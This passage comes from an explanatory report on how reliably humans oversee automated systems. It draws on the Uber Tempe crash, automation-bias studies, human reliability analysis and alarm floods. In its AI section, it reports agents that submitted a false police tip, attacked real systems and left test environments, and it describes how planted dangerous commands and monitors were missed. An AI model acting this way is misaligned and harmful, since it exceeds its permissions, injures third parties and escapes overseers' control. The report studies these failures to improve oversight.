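Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes would have acted at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test organisation repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the same model of car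 either avoided it or slowed significantly. A driver who took 3 seconds to respond to the warning would have been too late, so losing the automatic brakes mattered more than losing the warning.

Uber's replacement did less. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited 1 second so that it could check the hazard was real or the operator could take over. It gave no alert when the wait began. If the limited braking force Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber designed it this way because false alarms might have made the car brake violently for no reason. That was a real concern in an experimental car, but the design left the operator responsible for every emergency the software recognised late.

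Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave the recording task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet, and this allowed the company to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The change removed a second observer, who would have noticed a television programme playing. It also gave the driver a competing task that was a reason to look away from the road, and tasks of this kind produce complacency in experiments.

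After the crash, Uber made changes that did not rely on the person in the driver's seat being more careful. It restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own software's emergency braking. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

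Only the operator faced criminal charges. Houck reports in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber. NHPR quoted the prosecutor, who said Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving the operator alone in the car.

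In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the pattern the defence was describing. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Headlines blamed human error, but the operators who shut off cooling pumps were relying on instruments that did not show them how much water was in the system.

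Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators spent months on the accidents and traced the fault to the manufacturer's software before the public learned of them. In Tempe, the video of the operator glancing down appeared within days, and the police chief said almost at once that Uber was probably not at fault.

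The concept fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez had a working steering wheel and brake, a clear view and probably enough time, so the operator's control at that moment was not especially limited. But Vasquez had no control over whether the car would brake in an emergency, when it would sound an alert or whether anyone sat in the other seat. A court can reasonably punish an operator for watching television, but someone judging a safety case has to estimate how likely the next operator is to be looking away, and a conviction changes that likelihood very little. A company that treats the operator's guilt as a full explanation will probably keep assuming in its safety argument that operators will be watching.

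### Partial automation in ordinary cars

Drivers of ordinary cars with Level 2 automation have much the same job as Vasquez, with less training and nobody supervising them. The NTSB found that drivers' inattention and their overreliance on Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known Level 2 system, were part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

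The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. Its findings suggest that drivers in many crashes had time to respond but were not watching. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds before impact, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least 10. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States for a software update that added warnings and restrictions to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

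In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was pressing the accelerator while reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

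Field studies are better evidence of how often drivers stop watching than the jury's percentages, which concerned liability for a single crash. In one study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, 20 people drove cars with driver assistance for four weeks. Those whose system handled both steering and speed became more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT examined 290 occasions when Tesla owners switched Autopilot off, and found that the drivers looked away from the road more while it was on than after they took over.

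Both studies show that attention measured in a driver's first hour with a system is a poor guide to the same driver's attention a month later. The samples were small, though, and neither study shows that the cars crashed more often. A driver may choose to look away on an empty, straight road, where it is less dangerous.

### Countermeasures

The obvious remedy is a camera that detects when the driver looks away. Uber installed one after the crash. When the operator's gaze left the road for several seconds, it immediately alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said this began to address the problem. On the Tempe trip, such a camera would have detected many glances away from the road, including the one that lasted 26.5 seconds. Uber already had a camera pointed at Vasquez before the crash, but nobody was reviewing the recordings, so it did not count as a safeguard.

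A camera can show where people are looking, but not whether they are ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car failed to avoid an obstacle directly ahead, 21 drivers (28%) hit it while looking straight at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Driver monitoring therefore provides evidence that the driver will see a hazard, but a safety case that cites it needs separate evidence that the driver will respond.

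Escalating alerts become louder or more insistent if the driver does not react. People respond to them, but also learn how little they have to do. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about 3 seconds by nudging the steering wheel, which silenced the warning whether or not they then watched the road. Alerts provide more protection if the last stage does not need the driver, as in the automated lane-keeping systems that slow the car to a stop.

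Mackworth's results support shorter shifts, since the decline did not appear when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. After the crash, Uber limited operators to 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, which may have helped with fatigue but was eight times as long as Mackworth's half-hour watch. The limit would have made no difference in Tempe, where Vasquez's longest glance away came about 15 minutes after the car reached public roads and the crash came after about 39. Rest breaks help people who are trying to watch and getting worse at it, but not someone who has decided that there is no need to watch.

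A second person can notice what the first misses, and can notice that the first has stopped watching. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person helps less than one might expect. Two people who have watched the same car behave perfectly for a month have the same reason to relax. If each misses one failure in ten, an analyst may not claim that both will miss the same failure only one time in a hundred, unless something keeps their attention independent.

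Inserting test faults addresses the cause of complacency by making failures less rare. Airports do this by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. There is good evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), volunteers searching pictures for tools missed 7% of the targets that appeared in half the pictures and 30% of those that appeared in one picture in a hundred.

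The method is harder to use with a machine that acts by itself. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it and might end up doing the whole job themselves while also checking the computer. Engineers also cannot safely make a car appear to ignore a real pedestrian. They can put the faults into training instead. Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), using a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it might. They still did not check everything they needed to, and some followed a wrong diagnosis.

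## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Organisations that use AI often rely on a person to catch its mistakes, much as Uber relied on Vasquez. "Human review" can mean three quite different tasks, however. A person may judge recommendations one at a time, approve an AI agent's actions before they run, or watch a running system in order to stop it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, for example by running commands on a computer or filling in web forms.)

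| Task | What the person has to go on | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a recommendation | The recommendation, often with the evidence behind it, such as an X-ray | Usually minutes, depending on how many cases are waiting |
| Approving an action | The text of the request, and what the person remembers of the task | As long as the person likes, because the agent waits, though more requests will follow |
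| Watching a running system | A log or an alert, which may appear only after the action | Until the harm is irreversible, which may be less than a second |

A safety argument needs evidence about the particular task it relies on people to do. Someone who is good at spotting wrong diagnoses at a desk may not be able to stop an AI agent before it finishes its work.

### Judging one recommendation at a time

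In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. They showed the radiologists a suggested rating from an AI system with each X-ray. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
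| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled X-rays right. They could see the X-rays themselves, so they had the information they needed to disagree. The result is about how people treat a suggestion, so it does not depend much on how good AI was in 2023. It may even overstate how well people catch errors, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a good system would produce.

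Doctors who use chatbots make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, a now outdated model. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Average accuracy was 85% with the unaltered advice and 73% with the flawed advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 62%. So trained physicians with more than 12 minutes per case still missed errors, although they did far better than the radiologists.

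Results from studies of public officials are more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and reported them in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more willing to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it doesn't show that officials catch wrong predictions, because people can defer too much to both. In one of the earlier experiments, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants did not, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them more alert.

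Human review helped at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computed risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information besides the score, since they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. The study used records of real decisions rather than an experiment.

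In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where the people had been better than the AI at the task, and worse where the AI had been better. As AI systems improve, more reviewers will be less accurate than the system they review. A less accurate reviewer can still catch a particular kind of error that the system tends to make, but the safety argument then has to name that kind of error and show that reviewers catch it.

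To show that people catch an AI system's errors, a study has to compare the person and the AI together against the AI alone. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, made a different comparison. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists. This is good evidence that AI can help radiologists, but not that radiologists catch the AI's errors.

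An analyst cannot tell from one accepted recommendation whether the reviewer relied on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in their legal analysis, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, that a bias shows up only over a series of decisions. For many decisions, the right answer is also hard to establish. They also warn that attempts to prevent over-reliance can make people reject good recommendations, which may do harm. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will catch every error, so a test has to count wrong rejections as well.

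### Approving an agent's actions before they run

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 30 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and accepts 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also accepts 97%, but catches about one dangerous request on average. If just one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9%, and a rate of 97% would suggest too much caution.

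These reviewers can be told apart by their detection rate, the share of known bad actions that they refuse. Measuring it requires planting dangerous requests, because in ordinary usage data nobody knows how many such requests users let through.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it did not run it.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also put the same commands through an automatic check, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

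| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. So the testers did worst on the commands for which a human backup would have been most useful. Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

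Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. A safety argument based on the detection rate in the first ten minutes of work would therefore overstate the protection in the third hour.

The experiment has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a change to it. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers had agreed to take part in an evaluation, while a developer in the middle of a project wants to finish it and might read less carefully. Even if real users were three times as good at catching dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half of them.

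Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm.

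The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task. Claude Code presents plans less often than it requests permission, and it has to explain the purpose of the work in a plan, whereas a permission request may show only a line of code. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety. Still, the contrast suggests that users may give more thought to a few decisions about whole plans than to hundreds about single commands.

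An agent's request for approval may also leave out what the user most needs to know. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent set out to delete branches on a shared server. To judge that command, a reviewer has to know whether anyone else still needs those branches.

Many actions never reach a person for approval. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without an approval request, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these requests. Anyone who relies on user approval in a safety case has to establish how many of the dangerous actions the user would see.

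In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Control goes back to the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is reasonable if they will look closely at a few important changes, but it is not evidence of how many errors they will catch.

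### Watching a running system in order to stop it

A person watching an AI agent has limited time to intervene, like the driver of the lane-keeping car. Several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how much faster an agent can act than people can detect its errors.

| Incident | What the agent did | When people found out |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Submitted one web form on 18 July | Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later |
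| Malicious software package | Published a package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems | Anthropic found it in a review that began on 23 July |
| Break-in at outside organisations | Worked without human input in January, in a run of somewhere between 10 and 34 hours | Anthropic found it in August |

In the first case, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled it in as if it might have information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action and calls the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*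 (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of the notification. The 81 days cover both detecting the tip and reporting it, so Anthropic may have known about it for some time before telling the police. But a faster human response could not have prevented the submission, because a single click started and completed it. A person watching has practically no time to stop an action like that and can at best limit the consequences, so preventing it requires a technical block or a refusal beforehand.

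The other two incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found out. On 21 July, its competitor OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

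Finding the incidents took about a day once somebody looked. Nearly all of the delay came before that, when the records existed but nobody was checking them for this problem. The statement "staff can inspect the logs" in a safety case would have been true throughout those months.

The search missed a set of records that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found the January incident only while gathering material for an outside investigator. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these, and an AI model reviewed them. At one minute each, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to read those 9.2 million records, or roughly 85 years for one full-time employee. At this scale, people can check only what software selects for them, so the analyst has to include the software's misses in the estimate, as with any alarm.

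Even if the software had alerted someone the moment the malicious package appeared, a response could have taken 10 minutes. Johnsen and Park (2025) observe in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people in a crisis may need that long to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. Their work concerns industries such as transport and oil and gas, so the figure is only a rough guide here. A response in 10 minutes would have cut the package's time online by about five-sixths, though some of the 15 systems might already have run it. In the actual incident, the public software library's automatic security system removed the package without help from anyone at Anthropic.

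People have a better chance of catching a slower attack. Someone who read the logs once a day could have caught a 34-hour run while it was still going, but a 10-hour run that started just after the daily check would have finished before the next one.

These cases cannot give a detection rate because they exclude incidents that nobody has found. They also come from tests and internal use. The hacking tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the delays do not show how long detection takes in a product with live monitoring. But the delays are strong evidence against assuming that a company will detect incidents promptly merely because it has the records and skilled staff.

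Anthropic's changes since then rely less on a person reacting quickly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects a model trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. As with automated lane-keeping systems that slow a car to a stop, the system reaches a safe state first, and the person can take 10 minutes or an hour to work out what happened. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which is close to eliminating the hazard, the option safety engineers prefer most.

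### Before an argument credits a reviewer

In an invented example, a benefits office uses AI to recommend which applications to refuse, and its safety case relies on the statement "a caseworker reviews every refusal". A testable version would be:

> A caseworker who has read the applicant's documents and has 10 minutes per case overturns at least 90% of wrongful refusals, and can do so without a supervisor's consent.

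The caseworker needs the documents because the AI's summary may leave out the payslip that the AI overlooked. If the only evidence comes from the system under review, a mistake can look consistent. Automatic reviewers have the same weakness. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the records of the hacking tests, it missed the malicious package because it treated the model's statement that the environment was a simulation as true. The check in Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic found that the check did worse when it also saw the agent's explanations and the results of the agent's earlier actions.

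A caseworker who has the documents may still miss the AI's errors if they read only to confirm its answer, as the radiologists may have done. The office could ask for the caseworker's own decision before showing the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's answer did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an office that adopts one should check after a few months whether staff have found a way around it.

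It is easy to check whether caseworkers have enough time for their reviews. A caseworker who gets 60 refusals in a six-hour day has 6 minutes for each. If a review takes 10 minutes, the caseworker can complete only 36, and the claim fails however accurate the reviews are. The office then has to hire more people, send fewer cases for review or claim less credit for the reviews.

The office can measure how often caseworkers miss the AI's errors by mixing known wrongful refusals into their ordinary work and counting how many they overturn. It should do this both early and late in the day, and with the kinds of mistake the AI actually makes, since people may catch a wrong date of birth every time but hardly ever catch a misread medical report. It should also count the correct refusals that caseworkers overturn. To credit a supervisor as a second reviewer, the office needs the supervisor's detection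 rate on the errors that caseworkers missed, which may be much lower than the supervisor's rate on all errors.

Finally, the caseworker must be free to disagree. At the hotline in Allegheny County, staff overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so a small obstacle does not necessarily stop people from correcting errors. But if a caseworker has to write a page to overturn a refusal and only click a button to confirm it, or if overturned cases count against a daily target, the office should expect caseworkers to confirm more refusals. The planted cases should therefore go through the real system, with the same forms and targets, because spotting an error protects the applicant only if the caseworker also corrects it.

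## Putting a probability on human failure

A benefits office can measure how often its caseworkers miss wrongful refusals by planting a few hundred among their cases and counting the misses. The operator of a chemical plant may face a particular emergency once in ten years, which is too rare for anyone to count failures this way. Engineers who need a figure for a fault tree instead use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a given task. The result is a human error probability, which Hussey and Atchison define as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error.

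### A base rate and its multipliers

In many of these methods, the analyst takes a base rate for the type of task and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. One of the simplest is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005. It has a base rate of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then chooses a level for each of eight factors. According to Boring and Blackman, the levels typically represent normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and some factors also allow credit for unusually good conditions. These are the multipliers for diagnosis for four of the factors:

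| Factor | Adverse conditions | Normal | Favourable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Too little: failure is certain; barely enough: × 10 | × 1 | Extra: × 0.1; ample: × 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: × 5; high: × 2 | × 1 | None |
| Experience and training | Low: × 10 | × 1 | High: × 0.5 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading: × 50; poor: × 10 | × 1 | Good: × 0.5 |

The other four are the complexity of the task, the quality of the procedures, the person's fitness for duty and how the organisation runs its work.

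In a hypothetical chemical plant, the pressure in one vessel sometimes climbs dangerously. When an alarm sounds, the operator has to work out what is wrong and shut the feed valve. Stress is high and the display is poor, but all other conditions are normal.

- diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2
- action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002
- total: about 0.2

The operator would fail about one time in five. With a normal display, the total probability of failure would be 0.022, or about one in 45. Nearly all the risk comes from the diagnosis, so spending money on the display would reduce the risk far more than spending it on a valve that is easier to operate.

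If the operator also had little training, the diagnosis figure would be 0.01 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 2, which cannot be a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors:

corrected probability = (base rate × multipliers) ÷ (base rate × (multipliers − 1) + 1)

Here that gives 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67.

The analyst has to compare the time available with the time needed before using any other multipliers, because too little time overrides them all. If the vessel will burst 5 minutes after the alarm and the operator needs 8 minutes to work out the cause, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1. Without this rule, a highly trained operator with a good display and normal stress would get a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 for the diagnosis, or one failure in 400, despite not having enough time to finish it.

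The rule still treats the time needed as a single number, although response times vary widely. Suppose most operators need about 3 minutes but one in five needs more than 5. The probability of failure is then at least 0.2. An analyst who looked only at the typical operator could enter "normal" for time and get 0.022. NRC staff deal with this in IDHEAS-ECA, their newer method, by estimating two probabilities. One is the chance that time runs out, and the other is the chance that people get it wrong although they have time. For this operator the combined figure is:

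1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.022) ≈ 0.22

### Where the base rates come from

Much of the field goes back to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* set out the method in a 1980 draft and a final version in 1983. Its tables give error rates for small tasks such as misreading a gauge or choosing the wrong switch from a row. Swain and Guttmann had few records of errors in nuclear plants, so they adapted figures from other industries and military work and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The official documents for SPAR-H did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from, so Boring and Blackman wrote a paper to reconstruct their origin.

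Better data are hard to get because competent people seldom fail. Idaho National Laboratory recorded the errors of 36 professional and 36 student operators on simplified reactor simulators. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) used only the students' errors because the professionals had made so few. Anyone applying such error rates to a licensed crew in a real control room has to use judgement to adjust them.

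In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a test of THERP and two other methods against known error rates. Thirty British practitioners used one of the methods to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks, without knowing the real rates. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate, and 38% were within a factor of three. So if a practitioner estimates 0.02, the real rate is probably between 0.002 and 0.2, but there is a more than one in four chance that it is outside that range. The estimates did rise and fall with the real rates, so the methods are some use for finding which tasks are most likely to go wrong.

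A later international study compared predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a control-room simulator at Halden, Norway. Teams using different methods often gave figures for the same task that differed by a factor of ten or more, and many of the figures were too low for the hardest tasks. In a US follow-up, several teams applied the same method to the same tasks and also disagreed, so the choice of analyst can matter as much as the choice of method. NRC staff developed another IDHEAS method, for reactors running at power, partly to reduce these differences. The NRC had earlier compared the main methods with its own list of good practices, but a method that covers all the right topics can still predict badly.

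### The operator as a protection layer

Chemical engineers often skip this analysis and use a round number. In layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out in a 2001 book, the analyst lists the safeguards that could each stop an accident without help from the others. Each gets a failure probability, usually rounded to a power of ten. An operator's response to an alarm may count as one of these layers, with a failure probability of about 0.1, if it meets these conditions:

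- The alarm and the operator are independent of whatever caused the emergency and of the other layers. The alarm has its own sensor, for example.
- The alarm is clear. It points to one problem, and the operator knows what to do about it.
- The operator has enough time to notice, diagnose and act, and the plant has time to respond. Companies often ask for at least 10 minutes, and more if someone has to walk to a valve.
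- The action is in a written procedure, and operators practise it.

The figure of 0.1 is a convention, not an estimate for any particular operator. SPAR-H puts the probability of failure at twice that figure for the operator with the poor display and at less than a quarter of it for the operator with the normal one. Since practitioners' estimates are so often wrong by a factor of three or more, rounding to 0.1 at least avoids implying precision that nobody has. But the figure is meant for practised responses to plant alarms. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones, so 0.1 would have badly underestimated their rate of failure.

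Suppose the pressure in the vessel climbs dangerously once in ten years, a relief valve fails to open one time in 100, and the operator fails one time in 10. The vessel then bursts with a frequency of:

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

That is once in 10,000 years. The result changes in proportion to the figure for the operator.

| What the analyst finds out about the operator | Probability that the response fails | Bursts per year |
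|---|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| The operator fails half the time | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| The faulty sensor that causes the emergency also silences the alarm | 1 | 0.001 |

In the last row, a pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, so the controller that relies on it keeps feeding the vessel. If the alarm relies on the same sensor, it won't sound, and even a well-trained operator will have no reason to act and no longer counts as a layer. The relief valve still works because the pressure opens it directly.

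A shared cause like this matters even when it is behind only a few of the emergencies. If the stuck sensor causes one in ten of them, the operator's average probability of failure is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The vessel then bursts nearly twice as often as originally calculated. To find such causes, the analyst can list the faults that could start the emergency and check what else each one disables, including power supplies, network connections and the displays the operator would use to confirm the alarm.

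### Milford Haven and alarm floods

A single fault can also set off so many alarms that the operator cannot pick out the one that matters. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor triggered three or four alerts, and in a refinery a single fault can trigger hundreds.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons filled the vessel and then escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipework of the flare, which burns off waste gas. The pipework could not withstand so much liquid, and a pipe broke. It released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The explosion injured 26 people and did about £48 million of damage.

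In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators had to handle 275 alarms. Even if they had divided the alarms equally, each would have had less than 5 seconds per alarm. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, says in its guidance that 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes of an emergency is about the most an operator can manage. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the screens gave them no overview of the process. They also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

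An alarm on the overfilled vessel might have met every condition for a protection layer if it had sounded alone. An analyst who tested each alarm separately would then have credited the operators with a response they could not make. The conditions have to hold during an emergency, so the analyst needs to know how many other alarms the same fault will set off, and over what period. Plants that keep alarm logs can roughly estimate this from past upsets. If the fault will set off 20 alarms a minute, there is no basis for a 0.1 probability of failure, and it is safer to assume that the response will fail.

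The accident also shows that one of the other layers can count as successful in a calculation without preventing an accident. The vessel calculation counts the relief valve as successful if it opens. At Milford Haven, the relief system opened and passed liquid to pipework that broke. HSE lists a plant modification made without assessing its consequences among the causes. A calculation done before that modification would not have shown the change in risk.

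IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, said the lessons from the accident included writing down what the operator should do about each critical alarm and limiting the alarms to a number that one person can monitor. It also wanted a high liquid level in the flare system's collecting drum to promptly trigger removal of the liquid, at a rate fast enough to stop the drum from overfilling. If removal starts automatically, it doesn't depend on an operator finding one alarm among 275.

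### Adding a second person

A common way to lower the estimated probability of human failure is to have someone check the operator's work. But two people who share a control room, instruments and an employer seldom fail independently, so the analyst cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities. Hamza notes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that even the first major reactor safety study, WASH-1400 of 1975, did not treat human failures as independent.

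In THERP, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence based on how closely related the tasks are and how near they are in time and place. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second person fails, given that the first has failed. *k* is the probability that the second person would fail if the two were independent. The last two columns assume an independent failure probability of 0.01 for each person.

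| Dependence | Formula | Second person fails, given that the first did | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

With high dependence, the checker only halves the failure rate, whereas simply multiplying the two failure probabilities would give a hundredfold improvement. Replacing the checker with someone ten times as reliable barely helps, because (1 + 0.001) ÷ 2 is still about 0.5. Reducing the dependence from high to moderate cuts joint failures by 70%. A team that wants more from a second checker should therefore give that person separate information before adding more training.

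All five formulas are versions of one equation, as Yang and Park point out:

probability of failure = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

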